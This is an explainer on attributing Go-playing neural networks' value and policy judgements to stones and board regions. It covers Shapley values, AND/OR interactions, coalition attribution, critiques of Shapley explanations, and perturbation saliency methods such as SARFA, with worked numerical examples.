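# Explaining Go-playing neural networks by attributing their judgements to stones and board regions

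## How a Go program chooses a move and what an attribution claims

Go is a board game in which two players each try to surround more of the board than the other. Computer programs played it poorly for decades, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. A year later, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned to play without human games. Programs of this family now play better than any human. They output a move and an estimate of the chance of winning, but give no reasons for either. Several research groups have tried to recover the reasons by measuring how much each stone, or each part of the board, contributes to the estimate.

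Players have a practical interest in this. Go teaching rests on principles that people worked out over centuries, and programs sometimes make moves that contradict those principles. *Explaining AlphaGo* (Ling, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points to decisions in AlphaGo's public matches that no existing principle could explain. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) asks how people could learn from a network that may hold knowledge no human player has. At present, a player who reviews a game with a program might learn that a move lowered their chance of winning by eight percentage points. They can step through the continuations the program examined, but each of them ends in another percentage.

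### Stones, liberties and life

Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty intersections next to it along the lines. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. The opponent captures a chain by filling its last liberty, and the whole chain is then removed from the board. A chain with one liberty left is in atari. At the end, each side counts the points it occupies or surrounds, White adds compensation for moving second (typically 7.5 points), and the higher total wins.

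Players also use a looser term, group, for stones of one colour that are near enough to help each other. Whether a group survives depends on its eyes, the empty spaces it encloses. Under most rules a player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the stone captures something. A group with two separate eyes is therefore alive, meaning it cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once. A group that cannot get two eyes is dead, even while its stones are still on the board, and many groups are neither until somebody plays the deciding move. For example, a surrounded black group may have only three empty points in a row inside it. If Black plays the middle point, the group has two eyes and lives. If White plays there first, that one stone kills the whole group, which may contain perhaps a dozen stones.

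A stone in one corner can determine whether a chain in the opposite corner lives. In a ladder, White puts a black chain in atari, Black extends it by one stone to get two liberties, and White fills one of them, putting the chain in atari again. This repeats in a zigzag across the board until the chain reaches the edge, where Black can no longer extend it and White captures it. But if a black stone already stands on the diagonal path, even fifteen lines away, the fleeing chain connects to it and escapes, leaving White's pursuing stones with many weaknesses.

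A ladder may run for 50 moves or more, but amateurs can read it because nearly every move is forced. Neural networks learn to read ladders less easily. AlphaGo Zero mastered them late in its training. The data released with *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a paper on another such program, include a test suite of difficult ladder positions. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program whose input marks the stones that a ladder would capture.

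Influence is harder to define. Stones that face an open part of the board surround nothing yet, but they make it easier to attack there or take territory later. A wall of stones has great influence if it faces an empty side, but very little if the opponent already has a living group there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that handwritten evaluation formulas succeeded in chess but failed in Go because influence, territory and the viability of groups are holistic concepts that depend on context. This dependence also makes it hard to credit single stones. Zhou and colleagues observe that changing one or two stones can overturn the result of a game.

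### From a position to a move

A modern Go program learns to evaluate positions. The value network estimates how likely a side is to win from a given board position. The policy network assigns each legal move a probability of being worth playing. In programs like AlphaGo Zero, the two share most of their layers, so the names refer to two outputs of one network.

The policy and value networks both learn from games that the program plays against itself. The policy network learns to reproduce the results of the search described below. The value network has much less information to learn from, since each whole game provides only a win or a loss. Wu remarks that when one misjudged region causes a defeat, this result alone does not identify the region responsible. KataGo therefore also learns to predict the final score and the eventual owner of every point. Wu estimates that without these extra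 targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. A map of predicted ownership forecasts who will hold each point. It looks rather like an explanation, but it does not identify the stones that raised or lowered the estimate of winning.

Distant stones can affect the network's output, just as they can affect the game. Most of KataGo's layers combine information from neighbourhoods of three by three points. Wu added steps that take the average and the maximum of internal signals over the whole board and feed them back to every point, so the network's evaluation of a local fight can depend on stones elsewhere.

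Neither network picks the move alone. A tree search explores possible continuations in many passes, which programmers call playouts. Each playout starts at the current board and follows the tree downwards, taking at every step the move *c* with the highest value of

PUCT(*c*) = V(*c*) + 1.1 × P(*c*) × √N / (1 + N(*c*))

Here V(*c*) is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after move *c*, P(*c*) is the policy network's probability for that move, N(*c*) is the number of earlier playouts that went through it, and N is the number of playouts through all the moves available at that point. The constant 1.1 is KataGo's. At the end of the path, the program adds one new position to the tree, evaluates it with the value network, and includes that evaluation in the average for every move along the path.

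The policy network's probabilities and the average evaluations can favour different moves. Suppose the search considers only two moves and has made 100 playouts. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The policy network gave move A a probability of 0.8, and A has had 80 playouts with an average evaluation of 0.10. Move B began with a probability of 0.2 and has had 20 playouts with an average of 0.20. The formula gives A about 0.21 and B about 0.30, so the next playout goes to B. If B's average stays high enough for long enough, B will overtake A in playouts. When the search stops, the program plays the move with the most playouts, as *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes for AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which also plays chess.

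A move that looked unpromising at first can replace the policy network's top-rated move in this way. The network also evaluates many positions before each move. Wu's test games against rival programs allowed 1,600 visits per move, so the network rated roughly 1,600 positions before each stone, only one of which was the current position.

Four open-source relatives of AlphaGo Zero recur in the research on explanation. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. Ma, Pinkerton and colleagues report in *ELF OpenGo* that it won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Volunteers donated the computing time to train Leela Zero, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. MiniGo is a similar project by Tom Madams, Andrew Jackson and others. Wu's KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, while ELF OpenGo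 had needed about 2,000 of them for about two weeks.

### What an attribution measures

Zhou and colleagues convert the winning probability into an advantage score, the log-odds log(p/(1−p)), where p is the value network's probability that White wins and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.73 gives odds of about 2.7 to one and a score of about 1.0. An even position scores zero, and a negative score favours Black. Ling and colleagues likewise use the network's output before the last step that converts it into a probability.

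The score has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to split into parts that add up to it. But a one-unit change in score does not always change the probability by the same amount. Going from 0 to 1.0 adds 23 percentage points to White's chances, while going from 1.0 to 2.0 adds only 15.

An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to the network's output. The simplest way to get one for a stone is to remove the stone and run the network again. If White's probability drops from 0.73 to 0.60, the advantage score drops from 1.0 to 0.4, and the stone receives an attribution of 0.6. A masked board is a position from which the researcher has removed stones for such a test. A saliency map colours every stone or point by its attribution.

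The result of the subtraction depends on what else is on the board. A white stone that threatens a black group contributes little once the black group is gone. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a stone's effect over many combinations of other stones, and interactions measure the joint effect of a set of stones. Both need the network's output on masked boards, some of which look nothing like positions from a real game.

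Attributions can also look right to a Go player while being wrong about the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes, as opposed to what a person finds plausible. Ling and colleagues concede that nobody has a correct answer to compare attributions with, since strong players analyse the same board differently and the network may use patterns that no player knows. Whether professionals find an attribution map plausible therefore doesn't show whether it is faithful. Zhou and colleagues say that a set of theorems guarantees the faithfulness of their attributions. The theorems determine how the attributions relate to the network's outputs on masked boards, but not whether those boards are the right ones to use.

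### Rating a position, preferring a move, playing well

Someone looking at a saliency map usually wants to know why the program played its move. That can mean why the network rates the position as it does, why the program chose this move over another, or why the move is good. An attribution computed on the value network addresses only the first of these questions.

Suppose White has just played in the top right corner, the network's estimate for White is 0.73, and the saliency map highlights a white wall on the left side with an attribution of 0.8. This attribution means that the wall raises White's estimate. It doesn't show whether the wall had anything to do with the corner move. White's main alternative may have been a move on the lower side, and the wall may also contribute 0.8 to the estimate after that move. The wall's contribution would then cancel in a comparison of the two moves,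 even though the wall is the brightest area on both maps.

To explain the preference, a researcher would at least have to attribute the difference between the network's ratings of the two positions. That would still leave out the policy network's probabilities and the many evaluations of later positions. If the search rejected the lower-side move because a ladder fails twenty moves later, the network's ratings of the two positions may not reflect that failure.

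A Go move is good if it holds up against the best replies. A teacher can show this with sequences that the student can check on a board: this move threatens the corner, and if White resists here, Black captures there. A very strong network's high rating is good evidence that a move works, but such networks make mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that were built to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and beat it. A perfectly faithful attribution of a mistaken rating would explain why the network made the mistake, but a player who took it as advice would learn the same mistake.

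Researchers who explain only the value network know that they are leaving out other parts of the program. Ling and colleagues grant that AlphaGo Zero owes much of its strength to the policy network and the search, but they chose the value network because it gives the most direct information about how the program evaluates the current board. Zhou and colleagues chose it to keep the explanation simple. Both reasons are fair, but the results are sometimes described too strongly. Ling and colleagues write that their method disentangled "the rationale of each move". The method compares the network's activity with and without the newly played stone. Removing the stone does not put a rival move in its place, and the closest equivalent in a real game is a pass.

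## Dividing a position's value among its stones

The effect of removing a stone depends on what else is on the board, so researchers borrow from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group of players achieves together. Here the players are the stones of both colours, rather than the two opponents. They have no turns or strategies, and each is either on the board or off it. The total to be divided is the advantage score that the value network gives White, which black stones usually lower.

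A function v describes this game. For any set S of the stones treated as players, v(S) is the advantage score of the masked board that keeps the stones in S and removes the other stones being treated as players. With n such stones there are 2ⁿ masked boards, or 1,024 for ten stones and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat only ten stones as players and keep the rest of the position fixed.

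Three stones are enough to show how the methods work. In this invented position, a and b are White's stones and c is Black's.

| Stones on the board | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage score v | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

### Averaging over every order

Removing one stone at a time from the full board gives 1.2 for a, 0.8 for b and −0.7 for c. These values add up to 1.3, but the whole position is worth only 0.9. The two white stones help each other, so removing either one takes away the benefit of the pair, and the sum includes that benefit twice.

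Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953. Applied to Go, his method adds the stones to the board one at a time, in every possible order, regardless of the order in which they were played. A stone's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added. Three stones can be added in six orders. Stone a comes first in two of them and adds 0.4 each time. It adds 1.4 when only b is there, 0.6 when only c is there, and 1.2 in each of the two orders where it comes last, so its average is 0.87. The same calculation gives b 0.57 and c −0.53, and before rounding the three values add up to exactly 0.9.

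For n stones, the Shapley value of stone i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of stones in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the stones in S arrive before i.

Many other averages are possible. The usual argument for this one is that it is the only division that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the score of the full board minus the score with all the players removed. Symmetry requires two stones to get equal values if they change the score by the same amount in every setting. The dummy axiom gives zero to a stone that never changes the score. Additivity requires that if a game v is the sum of two games, v₁ + v₂, a stone's value in v is the sum of its values in v₁ and v₂.

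The first three axioms are easy to accept for Go stones, but additivity is harder to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that describes the axiom as "mathematically convenient". For value networks, it could at least mean that if a researcher adds the scores of two networks, the attributions add too. Without additivity, other rules would qualify, including one that gives nothing to dummies and divides the total equally among all the other stones. In the example, this rule gives a, b and c 0.3 each, so it credits the black stone with helping White. Additivity excludes such rules, but it is a choice about how to divide credit, and no experiment on a network could confirm or refute it.

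### Joint effects

The Shapley value compresses everything a stone does into one number. Interactions keep the joint effects separate. The interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where T runs over all the subsets of S, including S itself and the empty set. For a pair this means taking the score of both stones together, subtracting the score of each alone, and adding back the score with neither. So I(ab) = 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.0. White gains 1.0 from having a and b together beyond what they contribute separately. In the same way I(ac) = 0.2 and I(bc) = 0. For all three stones the sum is 0.9 − 1.6 − 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4. Perhaps c sits where it spoils the cooperation between the white stones. The interaction of a single stone is its effect alone: 0.4, 0.2 and −0.5.

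The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend. It is an AND interaction, because its effect appears only when every stone in the set is on the board.

A stone's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of every interaction it belongs to. Stone a gets all of its own 0.4, half of 1.0, half of 0.2, and a third of −0.4, which again totals 0.87. This also explains why the four axioms allow only one answer. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* proves uniqueness with unanimity games, in which the total is 1 if all the members of some set are present and 0 otherwise.

 

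All other games can be built from unanimity games, as the paper (2024) notes. In a unanimity game, stones outside the set get nothing by the dummy axiom, stones in the set get equal shares by symmetry, and those shares add up to 1 by efficiency. By additivity, a stone's share in any other game is the sum of its shares in the unanimity games, weighted by the interactions.

The equal split therefore follows from the axioms, regardless of how a Go player would rank the stones. Suppose a white group lives only if eleven surrounding stones and one stone on the vital point are all present. If that is the only effect, each of the twelve gets a twelfth of the value, although a teacher would point to the stone on the vital point. Kumar and colleagues give a numerical version of the problem. When a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets the same Shapley value, even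 if one is far larger than the others.

### When either stone is enough

AND interactions describe some Go positions awkwardly. Suppose a white group needs a connection to a living group, and either of two white stones, a or b, provides it. White gains 1.0 if at least one of them is present and nothing more from having both. When both are present, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the removal test gives each stone zero. The Shapley value gives each 0.5. In terms of AND interactions, a is worth 1.0, b is worth 1.0, and the pair is worth −1.0. These values add up to the correct total of 1.0, but the −1.0 only cancels the double counting.

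An OR interaction describes the same position with one number, an effect of 1.0 that is present as long as at least one of the two stones is. Its formula works from the opposite direction, by removing stones from the full board:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v_or(N without T)

Here N is the full set of players and T again runs over the subsets of S. The researcher chooses how to split the score v into v_or, the part assigned to OR effects, and v_and, the remainder. Zhou and colleagues set v_and(T) = ½v(T) + p_T and v_or(T) = ½v(T) − p_T for every masked board T, then choose the numbers p_T to minimize the sum of the absolute sizes of all the interactions. This kind of fit tends to push many interactions to zero. For the connecting stones, it gives one OR effect of size 1.0 rather than three AND effects with a combined size of 3.0.

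The Shapley values do not depend on how the researcher splits the score. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) prove in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that a stone's Shapley value is the sum of its shares of the AND and OR interactions that contain it, with each interaction divided equally among its stones.

### Why an exact fit proves little

The AND interactions of all the stones on a masked board add up to the network's score for that board. With a and c present, for example, the sum is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1, as in the table. Zheng and colleagues call the general result, which covers both AND and OR effects, the universal-matching property, and write that it ensures the explanation is faithful.

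But the interactions would add up exactly for any list of numbers. The interaction of a set is whatever remains of its score after subtracting the interactions of all its smaller subsets, so adding them back must return the score. If dice rolls replaced the eight scores in the example, the interactions would reproduce them perfectly too. OR interactions allow even more freedom, because n stones then have nearly twice as many interactions as masked boards, and many different combinations fit exactly.

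An exact fit therefore does not show how the network arrives at its scores. A network that counts liberties and one that recognises whole shapes would have identical interactions if they gave the same scores on the same masked boards. Zheng and colleagues also checked two of their formulas on trained networks and found average errors below one millionth for coalitions of up to five variables. The formulas are algebraic identities, so the small errors confirm only that the code computed them properly, although Zheng and colleagues take them as proof that the theory is correct.

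Sparsity, by contrast, reflects something about the network. A handful of large interactions could not normally approximate random scores for a thousand masked boards, so it is informative if they can approximate the network's scores. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that well-trained networks have few sizeable interactions under certain conditions. They concede that those conditions are hard to verify for a value network, so they measured the sparsity on KataGo. Since their fitting procedure searches for the sparsest answer it can find, the result should be compared with the sparsity that the same procedure would find in unrelated scores, such as the same numbers shuffled among the boards.

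### Three values for one region

Players usually ask about a wall or a group rather than a single stone. At least three methods can compute what the region {a, b} is worth in the example, and they give different values. Adding the Shapley values of a and b gives 1.43. Treating the pair as a single player, so that both stones are always added or removed together, gives 1.50. The coalition attribution that Zheng and colleagues propose gives 0.73. The table shows how much of each interaction each method assigns to the region.

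| Interaction | Size | Sum of Shapley values | Pair as one player | Coalition attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| c | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a, c | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| b, c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | −0.4 | −0.27 | −0.20 | −0.27 |
| Total | | 1.43 | 1.50 | 0.73 |

Coalition attribution counts only the interactions that contain every stone in the region. The region S gets a share of each one in proportion to its size:

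A(S) = Σ |S| / |T| × [I_and(T) + I_or(T)]

where T runs over all the sets that contain the whole of S. For {a, b} this gives 1.0 plus two thirds of −0.4. For a single stone, the coalition attribution equals the Shapley value.

Zheng and colleagues then prove where the rest went. The sum of the Shapley values in a region equals its coalition attribution plus the region's shares of all the interactions that contain some of its stones but not all of them. In the example these are 0.4 and 0.2 for the stones alone, and 0.1 from the interaction of a with c. Together they make 0.70, which is the difference between 1.43 and 0.73. (Zhou and colleagues state the same relationship with the sign reversed, which would put the coalition attribution above the sum.)

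A coalition attribution leaves out the effects of the individual stones, among other things. Suppose two white stones at opposite ends of the board each add 0.5 and don't affect each other. Together they are worth 1.0 to White, but their coalition attribution is zero. The attribution measures how much of the score depends on having all the stones of a region together, so reading it as the region's total contribution will often be wrong, sometimes by a lot. Coalition attributions also don't add up to the score of the position. In the example, {a, b} and c together get 0.20, and the other 0.70 is assigned to neither.

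Zheng and colleagues call the disagreement between groupings "naturally unavoidable" and say researchers should accept it instead of forcing it away. Their claim covers two different gaps. They define the conflict as the difference between a region's value as a single player and the sum of its members' values, which are 1.50 and 1.43 in the example. But their theorem explains the much larger gap between 1.43 and 0.73, which comes from their own definition of coalition attribution. The smaller gap arises because the pair takes half of the three-stone interaction when it counts as one player, sharing equally with c, but two thirds when a and b count separately. Interactions that contain only one stone of the region don't affect the smaller gap, because a lone stone and a merged pair both count as one player.

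Zheng and colleagues show that the conflict disappears when every interaction includes either all of the region's stones or none of them. Such a network would be very unusual, because no stone in the region could have any effect without the others. For ordinary positions, they are probably right that some conflict will remain as long as the method is the Shapley value.

Other methods have different inconsistencies. The Banzhaf value averages a stone's effect over all sets of other stones with equal weight, instead of over all orders in which the stones can be added. It gives stone a 0.9, stone b 0.6 and the merged pair 1.5, so the groupings agree for two stones. Zheng and colleagues note that this agreement fails for larger regions. The Banzhaf values of all three stones also add up to 1.0, while the position is worth 0.9.

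Faith-Shap (Tsai et al., 2023) minimises a squared error. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the fit pushes a set's score towards the sum of its members' attributions. They dismiss this as an engineering solution, although a compromise with a stated error may suit someone who needs a single consistent map. The Shapley-Taylor index (2020) keeps interactions separate up to a chosen order and divides larger ones among sets of that order. With a limit of two, {a, b} gets its own interaction of 1.0 plus a third of the three-stone interaction of −0.4, for a total of 0.87, while a and b keep their separate effects of 0.4 and 0.2. The reader must still decide how to combine these numbers into the value of a region.

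Another weakness of coalition attribution is that, unlike the Shapley value, it depends on how the researcher divides the score between AND and OR effects. For the two connecting stones, the region is worth −1.0 if all the effects are AND effects and +1.0 if there is a single OR effect. In the three-stone example, {a, b} is worth 0.73 under a pure AND reading and −0.87 under a pure OR reading. Both readings reproduce all eight scores and give the same Shapley values. The sparsity rule selects the AND reading here because its interactions have a combined size of 2.7, compared with 4.3 for the OR reading. Even the sign of a region's attribution can therefore depend on a reasonable preference for short explanations rather than on a measurement of the network.

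There is some evidence that the approach can recover a known structure. Zheng and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce 20 artificial functions, each a sum of AND effects they had chosen. They then measured the share of a region's total interaction strength that came from interactions containing the whole region. This share would be 0.64 for {a, b} in the Go example. It averaged 0.95 for regions that the target function always treated as a unit, 0.59 for regions it sometimes treated as a unit, and 0.01 for regions it never did. This is a real test, since the networks could have learned something else, but it is also the easiest possible case, because the functions consisted of the kind of effect the method is designed to detect. Nobody has a list of the true effects inside a Go network to compare against.

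### Objections to the whole approach

Kumar and colleagues object that the calculation relies on inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A masked board is always a legal position, since removing stones can't leave a chain without liberties. But a board with six white stones and one black one in a corner looks like nothing from a real game between equals, and the network's score for it, which may be close to arbitrary, still counts towards the average. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how much this can matter. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs used by a popular Shapley method, so the method's explanations made the models look fair. KataGo wasn't designed to deceive, but its attributions also depend on how it scores unfamiliar boards.

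The alternative is to average over realistic positions that contain the remaining stones. Kumar and colleagues argue that this also has problems. It requires a model of which stones tend to occur together, and it can give credit to an input that the network ignores if that input predicts another one. Removing stones avoids the second problem, because a stone that never changes any score gets zero credit.

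*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) challenges the uniqueness argument. A cooperative game can be set up for a given model in many ways, each with its own unique Shapley value, and the results are very different. The paper proposes a version called Baseline Shapley, in which missing inputs take fixed reference values, and proves a uniqueness result for it. Stone removal fits this version well because an empty point is a natural reference value, but it is still a choice. A player who wonders whether a stone was well placed may want to compare it with the same stone somewhere else, which would be a different cooperative game with different Shapley values.

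Attributions also depend on which output they explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that explanations of one model's probability, log-odds and final decision could disagree about which input mattered most, and even about whether an input's contribution was positive or negative. Suppose, for example, that two white stones each add 2.0 to White's log-odds in an even position and together add 4.0, so they have no interaction on that scale. When the same outputs are converted to probabilities, White's chances rise from 50% to 88% with either stone and to 98% with both, which gives a negative interaction of 28 percentage points. The advantage score is a sensible scale, but a claim that two stones "work together" applies only to the scale used to measure it.

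Kumar and colleagues also object that people who want an explanation usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, while a Shapley value averages over many comparisons that nobody asked about. They borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If both mutations are present, the Shapley values are two thirds for the temperature and one sixth for each mutation. The ranking is sensible, but the reader can't recover the rule from it. The same is true for a group that needs one particular stone and either of two others. Interactions do preserve the rule, but they give the reader more numbers to look at.

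Two papers criticise how Shapley values rank inputs. In both, an input is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing superfluous. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions in which an irrelevant input gets a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. Shapley values therefore can't be used to measure this kind of relevance. These results matter less to someone who wants to know a stone's average effect rather than which stones would guarantee the rating.

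The most general result is a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods, such as Shapley methods, that are complete (the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline) and linear (when the model is a sum of separate terms, an input's attribution depends only on its own term). For any attribution value and any way the output might respond to small changes in one input, a moderately rich class of models contains a model with exactly that attribution and response. A loan applicant whose income has a large positive attribution therefore can't conclude that a higher income would help. A test based on the attribution alone can do no better than guessing if it has to work for every model in the class.

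Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since these might do better than the worst case. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, and tested whether attributions could predict which way to change an input or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods that are complete and linear, performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based only on small changes did better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on the images.

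The theorem doesn't apply directly to stones, because its proof needs an input that can vary over a range and a stone is only present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. But the underlying problem is easy to reproduce with two stones worth 1.0 together. If White needs both, removing one lowers the position's value by 1.0. If they act independently, removing one lowers it by 0.5, and if either is enough, removing one doesn't change it. The Shapley value of each stone is 0.5 in all three cases.

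Defenders of Shapley explanations mostly answer critics by strengthening the mathematical foundations. The 2025 thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* proves that the Shapley value is the only explanation that satisfies a carefully restated set of axioms. The proof assumes a fixed rule for turning a list of present and absent inputs into something the model can evaluate. For Go, this means that once a researcher has decided to use masked boards, only one way of dividing the score satisfies the axioms. The proof doesn't address whether masked boards were the right choice or whether a player can use the result, which are the critics' main objections.

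Zheng and colleagues handle the two-stone example better because they keep the interactions. The full set of interactions is enough to distinguish the three cases and predict the effect of every possible removal, but so is the original list of scores. The interactions are more useful than the list only if a few of them account for most of the variation in the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly, as many times as necessary. In one of their examples, finding out whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Some questions about Go need far fewer. To find out whether a program's move depends on a particular stone, a researcher can remove the stone and see whether the program still plays the same move.

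## Removing stones to see which ones a move depends on

The simplest attribution method removes one stone, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. It then puts the stone back and repeats this for each of the others, so a position with 100 stones needs 101 runs, far fewer than calculating Shapley values exactly. Researchers call the result perturbation saliency, and their methods differ mainly in which outputs they compare.

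### From blurred pixels to missing stones

The technique came to Go from video games. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied programs that play Atari games from the screen image. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time, which might smudge the ball in Pong and leave the program less certain where it was. Each patch got two scores:

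policy score = ½ ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖²

value score = ½ (V(s) − V(s′))²

Here, s is the original input and s′ is the altered one. V is the program's estimate of its future reward, and π is the list of the policy's raw outputs, one per action, before they are converted into probabilities. The double bars mean squaring the difference for each action and adding up the results. Squaring removes the sign, so neither score shows whether a patch helped or hurt the player.

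Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, covered whole objects with the background colour and looked only at the action the program had chosen. An object's score is Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â), where Q(s, a) is the expected result of taking action a in situation s, â is the chosen action, and s′ is the situation with the object covered. The score is positive if the object is good for the player and negative if the player would be better off without it.

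In Go, removing a stone replaces blurring or masking part of the input. Programs like AlphaGo Zero don't output Q directly, but a researcher can estimate it by playing each candidate move and running the value network on the resulting position. The average evaluations from the tree search would also work, and an explanation based on them would reflect what the program found by looking ahead.

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object that both methods highlight pieces that have little to do with the move. In their main chess example, White moves a bishop and traps a black rook and queen. The white queen takes no part in this, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays, so both methods mark it as important. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive. This changes the policy, so the policy score of Greydanus and colleagues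 marks that pawn as important too.

### SARFA

The method that Puri and colleagues propose instead is called SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It first converts the Q-values of all the moves into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all moves that are legal both before and after the removal. The drop in the chosen move's share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), measures specificity. If a removal lowers every move's Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

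The second part, relevance, concerns the other moves. SARFA leaves out the chosen move, recalculates the shares of the rest before and after the removal, and compares them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) × log [P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

D is zero if the other moves keep the same shares among themselves, and it grows as those shares shift. SARFA turns it into a similarity K = 1/(1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as D grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

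S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low if either of the numbers being averaged is low, so a stone is supposed to score well only if removing it lowers the rating of the chosen move in particular and doesn't change how the other moves compare with one another.

Suppose a program considers three moves with Q-values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and plays A. The softmax gives A a share of 0.67. The table shows the effect of removing each of three invented stones. In the table, the policy score is calculated as if the Q-values were the policy's raw outputs.

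| Stone removed | Q of A, B, C afterwards | Greydanus policy score | Iyer score | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.53 |
| z | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Stone x supports White everywhere, like the queen in the chess example, and only SARFA gives it a score of zero. Stone y supports only move A, and SARFA ranks it first. Stone z does not support A, but it prevents C from being the best move. The relevance term should filter out this kind of stone, but z's score is almost as high as y's. Without the relevance term (K = 1), z's score would have been 0.59, so the term lowers it by only about a fifth.

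The filter can also miss such a stone completely. If removing z raised B and C by 2 each, their shares relative to each other would not change, so K would be 1 and z would score 0.62, more than y. Softmax shares depend only on the differences between Q-values, so Δp is the same whether A gets worse or all the alternatives get better by the same amount.

Whether z should get a high score depends on what the player wants to know. A player who asks why the program played A rather than C needs to hear about z first, but z doesn't help a player who asks how move A works.

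The scale of the Q-values also matters. If they run from −1 to +1, as Go evaluations often do, and there are 200 legal moves, even a certain win among 199 certain losses has a softmax share of only 0.036. Because Δp is so small, halving K from 1 to 0.5 lowers the SARFA score by only about 3%, and the map is in effect a map of Δp. Puri and colleagues include no scaling factor in the formula, so anyone applying it to a Go program has to choose one.

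### One Go position and a hundred chess puzzles

The evidence for SARFA in Go is one illustrated position, with saliency maps computed using MiniGo. Four white stones in the top left corner threaten a row of three black stones just above them. Black plays below the lowest white stone to begin surrounding all four and so rescue the row. The method of Greydanus and colleagues highlights almost every stone on the board, while Iyer and colleagues' score highlights only a few. SARFA highlights the four white stones and the nearby black stones that could help capture them.

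A Go player would probably find the third map the most sensible. But Puri and colleagues took their Go examples from a puzzle website, where positions have a clear tactical point, and judged the maps by whether they matched that point. One position can't show how often the method picks out the right stones, or how it handles a quiet move played for influence.

Puri and colleagues ran all their quantitative tests in chess. In one study, players solved puzzles with the help of the maps. The researchers also built a dataset of 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and the majority decided. SARFA's scores agreed with the experts better than the two older methods did, with an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that a piece the experts had marked would outrank an unmarked one about 92% of the time. The figure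 stayed at 0.92 when the researchers first removed a random piece that the experts considered unimportant. Combining SARFA's two parts with the harmonic mean also worked better than using either part alone or taking their average, geometric mean or minimum.

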